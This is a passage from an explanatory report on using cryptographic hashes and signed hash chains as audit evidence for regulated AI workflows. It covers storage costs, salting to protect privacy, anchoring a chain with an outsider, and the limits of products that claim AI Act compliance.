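A firm that can't or won't keep the content can keep a hash of it, which is a short code that a program calculates from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same code. Hashes are the digital fingerprints that Ojewale and colleagues used to link entries in their ledger.

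*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes a record that is always the same size. It has a fixed number of fields, typically eight to twelve, and each holds the hash of one fact about the event, such as the input, the output, the model version or the policy in force. The firm signs the whole record with a secret key so an auditor can tell who made it.

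In tests on artificial data, one processor core produced a record in about 28 microseconds, so a million would take less than half a minute. Kao estimates that a million records need a few gigabytes, including their signatures and other details. A million 8-kilobyte log entries take 8 gigabytes, and a million full agent traces take 500. The saving in space is large for agents but worth little for simple requests, which are cheap to store anyway. The tests covered a prototype rather than a system in commercial use, and Kao's company has applied for patents on parts of the technology, but the basic components are standard and widely used.

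To check a record, an auditor recalculates the hashes from the original event and compares them with the stored ones. If the bank has deleted the application, the auditor can't do this, and can't tell from the hash alone whether the system read the applicant's income as 3,100 or 31,000. But an applicant who saved a copy of her form could use the bank's hash to prove whether the system received exactly that form.

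A hash also works poorly for checking a rerun, because it matches only if the text is identical. If the model's second answer differs from the first by one word, the two hashes look unrelated, and the auditor can't tell a harmless rounding difference from a completely different decision. Karvonen and colleagues' token-by-token check needs the text itself.

Hashing alone doesn't protect privacy either. Anyone who has the hash of a yearly income in whole euros can quickly hash every number up to 200,000 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the firm has to attach a long random number to each fact before hashing it, keep that number secret, and give it to the auditor later. If the firm loses the number, the auditor can't check the record.

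Linking the records in a chain makes it hard to change an old entry without changing all the later ones. But the firm holds the signing key, so it could rebuild and re-sign the whole chain. The firm can rule this out by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator or a public register, because a rebuilt chain would not match it. Kao reports that sending one hash per batch of routine events, instead of one per event, is 10 to 100 times cheaper. The chain can't reveal an event that the firm never recorded, so detecting such gaps requires an independent count of the requests.

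Companies have begun to sell such records as evidence of compliance. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's product, which turns an agent's traces into a hashed ledger and produces evidence packages matched to Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act. The hashes can show that nobody has altered a package since the software made it, but not that it contains what Article 12 requires, because neither the Act nor a finished standard yet lists the required contents for most systems.

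For a firm with simple requests, deleting the text and keeping only hashes would not be worthwhile, because it would save less than $34 a month in storage. Hashes are more useful when privacy law requires the firm to delete the text, or when another company holds it. In the bank's case, the vendor could keep the full request for six months and give the bank a signed hash of it on the day of the decision. If the applicant complained within those six months, the bank could use the hash to check that the vendor's copy had not been altered.
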